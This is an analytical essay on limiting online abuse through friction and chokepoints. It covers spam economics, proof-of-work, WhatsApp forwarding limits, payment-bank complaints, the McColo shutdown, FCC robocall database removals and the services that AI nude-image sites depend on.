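Newsrooms can keep a record of the cameras they issue and ask staff for the original files. If a newspaper signs everything it publishes, an unsigned clip attributed to it would deserve suspicion, even if hardly anybody else signs. Similarly, an email supposedly from a bank that authenticates all its mail deserves suspicion if it fails DMARC. Checking for a missing signature works on the newspaper's own website, but a platform that strips the signed records would make genuine clips look suspicious too.

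Insurers have an even easier task because they can design the whole process. Suppose a car insurer receives 10,000 claims a year and asks customers to photograph the damage in an app that signs each picture. If 95% of customers can, inspecting the other 500 cars in person at €80 each would cost €40,000, and customers with older phones would not lose their claims. A signed photo does not prove that the damage came from the accident the customer described, so the insurer would still need to investigate suspicious claims.

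Courts already consider who made a recording and who has had access to it. The US federal rules of evidence let a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, without testifying at trial. The other side can still challenge the evidence. A court also has time to ask an expert whether a certificate has been revoked, which a phone app might not check. But C2PA records may not remain verifiable for long enough. Federal law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, while the image from Arizona's pilot stopped passing the check within about a year. A court should therefore treat a signature as one piece of evidence alongside testimony.

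Government agencies can sign their announcements, but most residents will find it easier to check the agency's website. Signatures are more useful to journalists and platforms that process many official videos and can check the signatures automatically. The agency also has to renew its certificates and keep old announcements verifiable.

The safest way to check a payment request does not rely on the recording. Suppose an accounts clerk receives a video call in which the finance director asks for an urgent transfer of €200,000. The clerk can hang up and call the director on a number from the company directory, or require a second employee to log in with a security key and approve the payment. Even a perfect deepfake would not help a fraudster pass either check. The company needs no new standard for this, only a rule that nobody may skip the check because a request seems urgent.

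Open social feeds meet few of the conditions. Anyone can post, most genuine files have no record, and viewers rarely know who should have signed. A platform can still display valid records so that photographers can prove where their work came from. But it cannot reasonably hide every file without one. If 10% of genuine files had records, the platform would remove 873 genuine items to catch 30 deceptive ones.

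## Raising the cost of sending in bulk

A platform that cannot tell honest senders from dishonest ones can still make bulk sending harder by adding friction. Friction is a cost, delay or limit that is small for ordinary use but large for bulk abuse. It works when abusers earn so little from each message that even a tiny cost removes their profit.

### What one spam email earned

In the spring of 2008, computer scientists measured how little a spammer earns. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's operators passed their orders through some of the hijacked machines, and the researchers ran eight of these relays themselves. They changed the links in the outgoing spam so that people who clicked reached a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money or personal details.

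Over 26 days, the computers behind these relays received instructions to send about 348 million pharmacy emails. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Their purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about 0.0008 cents per email.

If each email had cost 0.01 cents to send, the campaign would have cost about $35,000, nearly 13 times its revenue. Someone sending 10,000 emails a year would pay $1 at the same rate.

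Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time, so a customer would have paid about $28,000 for this campaign. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves to avoid paying that price. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, and that the whole botnet might have earned $7,000 a day.

Newspaper reports from 2002 and 2003 gave response rates for other campaigns of between 0.0023% and 0.013%, roughly 300 to 1,600 times Storm's. Part of the gap may come from differences in counting, since the Storm figure includes emails that never arrived. But a charge that stops one kind of spam may be far too low to stop another.

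### Paying for email with computing time

Few people wanted to pay for email. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) suggested that senders spend computing time instead.

In their scheme, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. The recipient's mail program checks the answer and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date. The puzzle has to be fairly slow to solve but quick to check, and solving many together must not take less work per puzzle than solving them one by one. If each puzzle takes ten seconds to solve, somebody writing to a friend will hardly notice, but a spammer can send only 8,640 emails a day from each computer.

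Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently, uses hashes for the puzzle. The sender's computer adds a number to the recipient's address and the time, calculates the hash, and keeps changing the number until the hash starts with enough zeros. Finding a hash that starts with 20 binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average. The recipient can check the result with a single calculation.

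Whether this could stop spam depended on how hard the puzzle had to be. Laurie and Clayton calculated the required difficulty in two ways in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004).

They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each machine would have to earn about $2 a day to cover its running costs and some pay for the spammer. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and at that price a machine would earn $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. To make this unprofitable, the puzzle for each email would have to take at least 43 seconds.

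But many spammers used other people's computers, so they would not pay for the computing time. The world was sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, and Laurie and Clayton wanted to reduce spam to 1% of that, or 250 million. If spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to limit each machine to 250 emails a day.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million computers |
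|---|---|---|
| Most emails each computer may send per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time to solve each puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Emails an average honest computer sends per day | 60 | 60 |
| Room for honest senders above the average | About 8 times, if their computers are slower | About 4 times |

Honest senders vary by more than that. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more. Under the looser limit, 0.62% of customers could not have sent all their usual mail, and under the stricter one, 1.56%. Many people also send mail in bursts, while a hijacked computer can solve puzzles all day. When Laurie and Clayton converted the limits to hourly rates, the looser one affected 5% of users and the stricter one 13%. All these figures assume that mailing lists would be exempt.

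According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme unusable. Her original design with Naor included exceptions for honest senders. Recipients could accept mail from regular correspondents without requiring a puzzle, and a central authority could use a secret shortcut to process bulk mail for a fee. Laurie and Clayton expected such additions to make the system complex and fragile.

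In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Debin Liu proposed giving new senders a hard puzzle, then an easy one after several clean emails. A sender caught spamming would go back to the hard puzzle. Liu cited industry research finding that more than 95% of mail from new internet addresses was malicious, so most of the burden would fall on spammers.

The scheme assumes that somebody can spot a hijacked computer within minutes. But an email provider that can do this could block the computer, so the puzzle would add little. Providers have since taken much the same approach without puzzles, by giving new domains little trust until they build a reputation.

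### The price of a fake account

Social networks can ration messages more easily than email providers because users need an account to post. Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone, so anyone who wants 1,000 accounts needs access to many phone numbers. Platforms can also limit how much a new account sends or delay its access to some features.

Sellers with large stocks of SIM cards get around the phone check by receiving the code and passing it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracked the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The average was 8 cents for Facebook and 11 cents for TikTok, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* Jon Roozenbeek,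 one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

As with a spammer's domain, whether they are trivial depends on how many messages the buyer can send before the platform blocks the account.

| Messages before the platform blocks the account | Cost per message at the British price | Cost per message at the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.002 cents | 0.1 cents |
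| 50 | 0.2 cents | 9.9 cents |
| 5 | 2 cents | 99 cents |

Even the lowest cost in the table is more than twice what Storm earned per email. A phone check that costs 10 cents to evade could therefore make the crudest spam unprofitable.

Platforms have little control over the price of a phone number, but they can block accounts sooner. Blocking an account after 50 messages instead of 5,000 raises the cost per message as much as making the account 100 times more expensive.

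Japan and Australia have high prices partly because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo identification. But if a platform accepts numbers from any country, a fraudster can buy a cheap foreign one. This is less practical on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users may see the number and wonder why someone claiming to be a neighbour has a foreign one.

The table also assumes that each message reaches one person. A public post can reach many thousands if the platform recommends it, so a 10-cent account adds almost nothing to the cost of each view. To make abuse more expensive on such a platform, the company has to limit how far posts spread.

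### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. The company cannot check their content, but it can limit how people forward them.

WhatsApp restricted forwarding after false rumours about child kidnappers led to mob killings in India. In July 2018, it started a test that let users forward a message to at most 20 chats at once, or five in India (Fortune, 2018). After six months it extended the five-chat limit to everyone, according to DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding*. In April 2020, WhatsApp announced that users could forward a message to only one chat at a time if the message had already been forwarded many times.

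The forwarding limit matters because its effect multiplies with each round. Suppose every group has 100 members, one in 100 people who see a message forwards it, and each forwarder sends it once to as many new groups as the app allows. With a limit of 20 chats, the message reaches 8,000 new groups in the third round. With a limit of five, it reaches 125, and with a limit of one, it reaches one. But if the message is so alarming that five in 100 people forward it, it reaches 125 new groups in the third round even under the one-chat limit.

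WhatsApp said total forwarding fell by 25% after the earlier limits. After the one-chat limit, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). Nobody outside the company could check these figures, and they cover jokes and prayers as well as false rumours. People could get around the limit by copying and pasting messages into other chats, as Gadgets 360 pointed out.

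The best independent evidence on the earlier limits is a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019). It used data from about 6,500 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, connected groups that shared members, and modelled a false message as an infection passing between them. The message spread up to 100 times more slowly with a limit of five chats than with the 256 that early versions of WhatsApp allowed. However, the most viral content still reached the whole network quickly.

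Delaying messages can be enough when they soon go out of date. About 80% of the images that appeared in more than one group had disappeared within two days. Slower spread would also give fact-checkers more time before an election or a riot. The researchers warned that a professional campaign could design its content to be especially alarming, and suggested temporarily restricting suspect users. Their model covers only public groups and predates the one-chat limit.

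Harmful messages have continued to spread with all these limits in place. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) uses data from 5,953 groups, shared by 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. A professional fact-checker examined 2,019 items that carried WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label in late 2023 and classified 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. These items spread further from group to group than ordinary ones. The study has no data from a period without the limits to compare against, so it cannot show how much worse the problem would have been without them.

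### Prompts before sharing

Some platforms ask users to think before they share something. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to encourage people to add their own comment.

*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) studied the prompt's effect on more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets fell by over 15% on average, but no more for outlets with a poor record for accuracy than for better ones, so the change slowed both true and false news. They fell by about 20% for liberal outlets and only 5% for conservative ones, apparently because conservative users more often ignored the prompt.

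Many of the additional comments it produced were not thoughtful either, since about 45% were a single word. Twitter dropped the change after the election.

The wording of a prompt can make a large difference. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 3,501 American Twitter users during the 2022 midterm campaign. Each person saw two false and two true political tweets and could share one of them.

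| What participants saw before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 30% |
| An extra click to confirm | 24% | No effect |
| A warning that much false news circulates | 17% | 38% |
| A link to a fact-check of the false tweets | 14% | 22% |
| Questions about each tweet's accuracy and political slant | 14% | No effect |

The warning worked best overall, because people shared fewer false tweets and more true ones. The fact-check reduced the sharing of false tweets slightly more, but it also discouraged people from sharing true ones. According to the study's model, the prompts worked mainly by making people think about their reputation and by making sharing take more effort. They hardly changed what people believed about the tweets.

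This suggests that prompts work best on careless users, who don't want their friends to catch them spreading nonsense. Someone running a fake account has no such reputation to protect and can click through the warning. Many ordinary users click through too. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), 66% to 78% of participants who had chosen to share disinformation still shared it after being prompted, depending on the prompt. But false posts need other people to spread them, so losing even a quarter of those people at each step could greatly reduce a post's final audience.

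### Cheap messages that fit each recipient

AI weakens frictions by making persuasive messages cheaper. Suppose an investment scam persuades one recipient in a million to pay $500. Each message then brings in 0.05 cents on average, so a friction of 0.2 cents per message makes the scam unprofitable. A platform creates that much friction if it blocks each account after 50 messages and a new account costs 10 cents.

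A message that mentions the recipient's employer and hobbies might persuade one person in 20,000 and bring in an average of 2.5 cents per message sent. If a human writer earned $12 an hour and needed five minutes for each message, it would cost $1 to write, and the fraudster would lose money. If AI writes it for 0.1 cents, the fraudster makes 2.4 cents before paying for the account.

A cost of 0.2 cents is no longer enough. The platform would have to block a 10-cent account after four messages, and many honest newcomers send more than that on their first day. Proof of work had the same problem, because requiring enough computation to stop abusers also stopped some honest users.

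AI also makes copies harder to recognise. A platform can count identical or nearly identical messages, but a spammer can now use AI to word each one differently. A forwarding limit misses these too, because each message looks as if nobody has forwarded it yet.

### Limits on reach and payment

Platforms can also allow unlimited uploads but reduce what people gain from them. In a survey of 40 social media platforms from mid-2025, *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found six that restricted payment for AI-generated content and five that had special limits on posting it.

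The music service Deezer limits the reach of fully AI-generated tracks by labeling them and leaving them out of its recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the company reported receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Uploading them costs almost nothing, but they account for only 1–3% of streams.

The low share does not prove that the exclusion works, since listeners might have ignored most of these tracks anyway. In addition, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that software played a track repeatedly to collect royalties. Such software does not need recommendations to find a track, so Deezer has to detect the fake streams and refuse to pay for them. These measures would work equally well against fraud with human-made music.

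YouTube doesn't let creators earn money from mass-produced or repetitive videos, whether or not they use AI. It clarified this rule in July 2025, when it renamed its policy on repetitious content "inauthentic content". A channel that posts hundreds of near-identical slideshows can lose its income even if YouTube never establishes that AI wrote the scripts. But YouTube has to decide when a series with a fixed format becomes mass production, and an honest creator may disagree with its decision.

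| Measure | What triggers it | Does the platform need to detect AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone check | Opening an account | No |
| Limits on new accounts | Age of the account and number of messages | No |
| WhatsApp's one-chat limit | Number of times people have forwarded a message | No |
| Prompt before sharing | An attempt to share | No |
| YouTube's payment rule | Mass-produced or repetitive videos | No |
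| Deezer's exclusion from recommendations | A fully AI-generated track | Yes |
| Meta's penalty for missing labels | Realistic AI content without a label | Yes |

Measures that need AI detection are only as reliable as the detector, and abusers can avoid them by switching tools. Limits on volume or behaviour still apply after a switch and also cover spam that people write themselves, so they are usually the better choice when the harm comes from quantity. Deezer's approach makes more sense if the aim is to protect human musicians from competition with AI, because a volume limit would not distinguish human music from AI music.

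### Newcomers and activists

A new protest group can look much like a spam campaign. It may open several accounts in one day, send the same message to thousands of strangers and ask them to forward it. A limit on new accounts would slow the group down just when it needs to reach people quickly. WhatsApp acknowledged in its 2020 announcement that people had used forwarding to organise public support for health workers.

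Limits on reach can favour established publishers too. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) found that recently established news sites lost visitors from Facebook, relative to Twitter, after Facebook began showing fewer posts that baited people into liking or sharing them. It also found some evidence that sites with more internet expertise recovered faster. A village newspaper may lack that expertise even when a professional spammer has it.

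Platforms can reduce the burden on legitimate senders by raising limits as an account builds a good record, and by offering a quick appeal to a person who can recognise a real campaign. Requiring photo identification for every SIM card would make fake accounts more expensive, but it could also help a government identify its critics. A personhood credential, which shows that the holder is a real person without revealing their name, would be safer if people could get one.

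### Attackers who do not need a profit

A spammer who sells pills stops when the cost per message exceeds the revenue. A government that wants to influence a foreign election may not expect any revenue, so no particular cost makes it stop. Higher costs only reduce how much it can buy with its budget. With $100,000, it could buy a million account verifications at the average British price, but only about 20,000 at the average Japanese price.

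That reduction is still useful, especially if the campaign needs many accounts to make an opinion look popular. But the attacker can respond by using fewer accounts more carefully or paying real people to post. Prices for fake WhatsApp and Telegram accounts tend to rise before national elections, and buyers evidently keep paying. The Cambridge researchers took the increase as a sign of demand from influence campaigns.

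### When one message is enough

Friction does little against harms that need only one message. A student who makes an intimate deepfake of a classmate can send it once to a group chat, and everyone the victim knows at school may see it within minutes. The student needs no fake account and would never reach a daily limit. A forwarding limit might slow the image's spread to other schools, but by then the victim has already suffered serious harm.

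Charging for each call would not deter some large frauds either. A fraudster who could use a cloned voice to get €200,000 from a company would still make the call if it cost €1 or even €100. The company can at least call back to check the request, but the victim of an intimate deepfake needs the firms that host the image to remove it quickly.

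## Cutting off payment, hosting and network access

Friction makes each message more expensive, but many abusers also depend on services unrelated to sending messages. A spammer who sells pills needs a website, a way to take card payments and somebody to post the parcels. Any of these services is a chokepoint if few firms supply it and a spammer who loses it cannot quickly find a replacement. Withdrawing it can stop many abusers at once, however cheaply they send their messages.

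### How to find a chokepoint

An investigator first lists every service abusers need, then counts the suppliers of each, giving more weight to suppliers that handle more of the abuse. If a thousand firms offer a service but three of them serve nearly all the abusers, the investigator has to persuade only those three.

Cutting off an abuser can fail even when there are few suppliers, because the abuser may be able to replace a lost one within minutes. Suppose each supplier drops a fraudulent shop after *T* days, and the shop then needs *R* days to find another. The shop is out of business for *R* / (*T* + *R*) of the time. The table sets *T* to 30 days and uses invented values for *R*.

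| Service | Time to replace it | Share of time out of business |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | 1 hour | 0.1% |
| Web hosting | 1 day | 3% |
| Card payments | 14 days | 32% |

A shop that keeps a spare supplier ready loses no time at all, so it also matters how much a spare costs.

### Following spam to the bank

Several of the researchers who had infiltrated the Storm botnet went on to study the businesses behind spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced one Viagra advertisement that a botnet sent in October 2010. A Russian company had registered the domain name in the link. A computer in China directed the browser to a web server in Brazil, and the payment page was on a server in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from India.

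Most spammers no longer ran such shops themselves. They advertised for "affiliate programs", which supplied the websites, took the payments, arranged delivery and typically paid the spammer 30–50% of each sale. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and used software to visit the sites. The sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software used 69,002 domain names but belonged to only 45 programs.

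To find the banks, the researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 went through far enough for the card's issuer to tell them which bank was acting for the seller. They bought only non-prescription products and software they already had a licence for, and no program received more than $277.

Only 13 banks appeared in the results, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The 95% figure weights each program by how much spam advertised it, not by its sales. It also assumes that every site in a program used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two exceptions.

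| Service | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives in 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars, with names for under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | Thousands of hosting companies, some charging $30 a month, and millions of hijacked computers |
| Card payments | Over 60% | Few banks willing to take such sellers, and at least five days to open an account |

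One Russian registrar served almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer it turned away could buy a new name elsewhere for less than a dollar. New banks were much scarcer. The researchers kept ordering for four more months, and many programs changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks they moved to was new to the researchers. Three large pharmacy programs moved to that bank.

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks, which issue the buyers' cards, could refuse to pay certain kinds of seller through banks known to handle those sellers' payments. Investigators could update a list of these banks by making a few undercover purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account. The researchers did not try to cut off any sellers themselves.

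### When brand owners complained to Visa

A large test of the idea began in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits, and the card networks made it easier for brand owners to complain. A brand owner would buy something from an infringing site and report the site to the card network. The network would then identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face fines.

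The seller's bank is an effective target because it has to refund customers if the seller disappears. To cover that risk, banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller that takes in $500,000 a month and has 10% held back for six months could lose $300,000 when the bank closes its account, whereas losing a domain name costs it about a dollar.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs for two years. They placed 429 successful orders and obtained data on about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a program that had stopped using an account.

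| Next attempt to buy | Account without a known complaint (185) | Account with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. For software sellers and pharmacies combined, they hardly changed the share that stopped taking orders altogether, but the results differed greatly between the two trades. Among software sellers, 38% of the accounts with a complaint had no further successful purchases, compared with 18% of those without one. Among pharmacies, the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints did not make closure more likely. The samples are small, and sellers may have turned away some orders because they suspected a test.

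The campaign against software sellers worked better than the one against pharmacy sellers because one large software company targeted every program and complained again whenever a program found a new bank. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such programs had closed. Complaints covered less of the pharmacy trade, which was larger and more profitable, but pharmacy sellers still suffered. One of their advertisers said that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

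Sellers also found ways around the complaints. Two sellers of pirated software kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and still selling other brands. Some pharmacies replaced "Viagra" with the drug's generic name to avoid trademark complaints. Others disguised their payments. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct business-type code, but by mid-2012 about 70% had a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

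Most of these tricks had drawbacks. Banks close an account as soon as they notice that its code is false, whoever complains. To keep out undercover buyers, some pharmacies demanded a scan of the customer's identity document, and an advertiser for one of them said that only about 10% of its orders were now completed. The complaints cost brand owners little more than a few test purchases.

McCoy and colleagues measured sellers' access to payments rather than the amount of spam. But the collapse of the software trade is strong evidence that cutting off payments can stop sellers, at least when their opponent is persistent. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, similarly concluded that cutting off payments to services that overload websites with traffic for a fee limited what those services could do.

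### The McColo shutdown

McColo was a hosting company in California. Its customers included fake pharmacies, distributors of child sexual abuse images, and the operators of several botnets, who kept their control computers there. Complaints to the company achieved nothing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) describes how the Washington Post showed its evidence to the two firms that connected McColo to the internet. Both withdrew service on 11 November 2008.

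Six large botnets lost contact with their control computers, and spam fell immediately, by some reports to a third of its previous level. Clayton confirmed the drop in the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The drop affected some filters more than others. One filter, which rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, had blocked up to 900,000 messages on some days but only about 50,000 a day after the shutdown.

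According to Spamhaus, which tracks sources of spam, McColo briefly reconnected through a reseller four days after it was cut off, and its botnets sent spam again until the network behind the reseller disconnected it. Two large botnets revived at the end of November. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) reported estimates of spam by December that ranged from less than half to about two-thirds of its earlier level. Google data in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) showed that spam had fully recovered by the second half of March 2009.

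The shutdown was still worthwhile. If spam fell by two-thirds and then rose steadily back to normal over four months, recipients avoided about 40 days' worth of spam, and only two companies had to act. But it would be hard to repeat, because the botnets had been vulnerable only while their operators kept so much equipment with one host, and there were thousands of others they could use. eWeek reported that Google's researchers thought spammers were adopting new strategies to avoid a similar takedown.

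### A list of permitted phone companies

The FCC can cut a company off from the American phone network by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Other companies may accept calls directly from a company only if it appears in the database. Companies have had to file there since 2021, and the database now covers every company that carries calls. Each filing describes the business, its use of caller ID authentication and its plan for preventing illegal robocalls.

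A phone company that ignores an FCC removal order still loses its connections, because other companies must block its calls. Steve Kramer, by contrast, could ignore the $6 million fine the FCC imposed on him for the fake Biden calls.

The FCC has used this power on a large scale. In December 2024, it told 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why it should not remove them. On 6 August 2025, it removed 185 companies, all of which had appeared in at least one investigation that traced suspicious calls back to their source. It removed over 1,200 more on 25 August (FCC, 2025). It later removed others, including 14 on 2 September 2026, when it gave other carriers two days to start blocking calls from those 14 companies (FCC, 2026).

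These totals are a poor measure of how many robocallers lost service. The FCC removed most of the companies because their filings were inaccurate or incomplete, and some may have carried few illegal calls or none. The largest group also had more than eight months' warning, long enough for a company that depended on robocalls to prepare a replacement.

The main weakness of the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database is that companies supply their own information. The agency's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) discusses dummy filings, which do not belong to any working company. A robocaller's phone company may keep one in reserve and resume business under that name after being removed from the database. One Owl Telecom shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two earlier companies that had received FCC warnings. Another filing contained the personal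 details of somebody who had no connection with the company.

A new listing is therefore much easier to get than a new bank account for a high-risk business. In July 2026, the FCC proposed holding back suspicious filings until its staff had reviewed them. It also asked whether to require companies to have a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company does not. The bank would have a reason to examine the company first, and a company that returned under a new name would need a new letter. The FCC could also collect some money toward a court-ordered fine even if the company owned nothing.

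### Twenty-five carriers and their partners

More than 11,000 companies have filings in the database, but a few seem to carry most of the illegal traffic. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. Its sample may not represent all illegal calls.

If the figures are roughly right, regulators have a short list of targets. But the benefit of removing these carriers depends on how easily illegal callers can replace them. If half of the illegal calls on those 25 carriers moved to other companies, removing all 25 would reduce the total by 40%, not 80%.

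A carrier's calls usually pass through other phone companies before they reach the person who answers. Those companies must take reasonable steps against partners that send them a high volume of illegal calls, but the FCC lets each company choose how. Consumer advocates reported that several companies kept accepting scam calls from the carrier SK Teleco even after investigators had repeatedly traced such calls to it. The FCC finally removed SK Teleco in June 2026.

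In May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring carriers to vet a company before accepting its calls. A carrier would have to collect copies of the identity documents of the company's leaders, the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it, and the address of a real place of business. It would also check the company's record with the FCC, speak to one of its owners or managers, and look for warning signs, such as staff photographs that AI may have generated. After accepting the company's calls, the carrier would have to monitor them and end the service if it had reasonable grounds to believe the company was sending illegal ones.

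The proposal would slow replacement, because a removed company would need to convince a new partner as well as file a new form. It would also give the partner, which earns money from the calls it accepts, a reason to refuse. It would still depend on the FCC finding and punishing carriers that only pretend to check.

### Are there fewer robocalls?

YouMail, which sells call-blocking services, estimates the number of robocalls from the calls its users receive. Its total includes appointment reminders and other calls that people may want. The table lists telemarketing and suspected scam calls separately.

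| Period | All robocalls per month | Telemarketing and suspected scams per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.40 billion | 2.14 billion |
| 2025 | 4.38 billion | 2.56 billion (January–September) |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | 2.13 billion |

The yearly totals come from Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* and the July figures from ConsumerAffairs (2026). The consumer group PIRG calculated the averages for unwanted calls in 2024 and 2025. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* presented PIRG's 2025 figure as the number of all robocalls, but it must refer only to unwanted ones because it is far below YouMail's total.

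Unwanted calls rose by about 20% in 2025, to their highest level in six years, while the total number of calls barely changed. By July 2026 unwanted calls had returned to roughly their 2024 level, although one month is weak evidence of a trend. The total number of calls in the 12 months to July 2026 was 48.7 billion, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022.

It is hard to credit the FCC's removals with much of this. Monthly robocalls reached a low in October 2025, two months after the largest removal, which is consistent with some robocallers losing their connections. But they then rose by more than 15%, and in July 2026 they were almost level with July 2025, before the removals. Robocallers may have found new carriers, as the botnet operators found new hosts after McColo, or the October low may have had another cause.

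### Websites that make nude images

The same method can identify weak points in AI abuse. Some websites use AI to turn a customer's ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude image. The publication Indicator examined 85 such sites in 2025 and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. Few customers would have needed a specialist criminal service to use these sites.

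The research on spam suggests how quickly a site could replace each service.

| Service | Main suppliers | If the site loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Google and a few other large firms | It can ask customers for an email address and password |
| Hosting and delivery | Large cloud companies and many smaller ones | It can move, perhaps to a slower or more expensive host |
| App distribution | Apple and Google | It loses customers who look for apps, but can still run a website |
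| Card payments | Banks that accept high-risk sellers | It may need days or weeks to open a new account |

Card payments are probably the best target, as they were with spam. An investigator could identify a site's bank by buying credits, without uploading anyone's picture. Losing Google's sign-in system would be only a small inconvenience to a site, even though it looks like a chokepoint if one only counts suppliers.

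Somebody would have to make the complaints, however. Wealthy copyright owners could pursue every seller of pirated software, but the victim of a fake nude image often does not know which site made it and cannot afford test purchases. A regulator or charity could make the complaints instead, but experience with pharmacies suggests that it would have to cover nearly all the sites and complain again whenever a site found a new bank.

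### Free tools on a home computer

These measures do not stop a person who makes the same images with an open-weight model on their own computer, because they do not need a payment processor, a host or a sign-in service. The only outside service they needed was the website where they downloaded the model. Such websites can refuse to distribute models built for this purpose, which would make the models harder for beginners to find, but they cannot recall copies that people already have.

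Closing the commercial sites could still prevent many images from being made. A student who acts on impulse may not own a suitable computer or know how to set up the software, and a website removes both obstacles for a few dollars. The benefit is hard to estimate because no one knows how many customers would switch to free tools.

There is also little to cut off when an abuser isn't running a business. The resident who posted a deepfake of the mayor took no payments and needed only an AI tool and a social media account, both easy to replace.

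### Displacement and cryptocurrency

Abusers who lose one service often turn to another. According to CBS News, pressure on robocalls since 2021 led more telemarketers and scammers to send text messages instead. Automated texts rose from about 7 billion in 2021 to roughly 19 billion in 2024, so regulators who looked only at calls would have missed much of the harm.

Moving to a new provider usually costs money, though. The pharmacies that changed banks lost sales while they searched for a new one, and many probably lost the money their old bank had held back. A good chokepoint makes each move expensive, and the pressure has to continue after the move. McColo's closure was a single event, so spammers had to recover only once.

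Cryptocurrency could let sellers take payments without banks. Some of the software sellers that McCoy and colleagues studied tried Bitcoin after losing card payments, without success. Few people owned Bitcoin then, in 2012, so the result may not hold today. But sellers still lose customers who find cryptocurrency too much trouble, just as the pharmacy lost customers when it asked for identity documents. Cryptocurrency is more useful to a criminal whose victims feel they have no choice, such as a blackmailer, than to a website that depends on impulse purchases.

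### Who decides whom to cut off

Cutting off services to stop fraudulent shops can also shut down lawful ones. Two companies disconnected McColo without a court order after a newspaper showed them evidence, and any lawful customers McColo had went offline too. A bank that fears a fine may drop a legal business, because one small customer is worth less to it than avoiding trouble with Visa.

Countries also disagree about what sellers may do. Levchenko and colleagues noted that selling some of the advertised goods may have been legal where the banks were, and that many people there saw the campaign against them as protection for Western companies. If card networks apply one country's rules everywhere, they can in effect ban a product where no legislature has.

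This objection is weaker when the target is clearly illegal and the evidence concerns a particular seller. A test purchase provides such evidence because it connects one site to one account. The objection is stronger when a firm cuts off a whole category of customers because checking them individually would cost too much.

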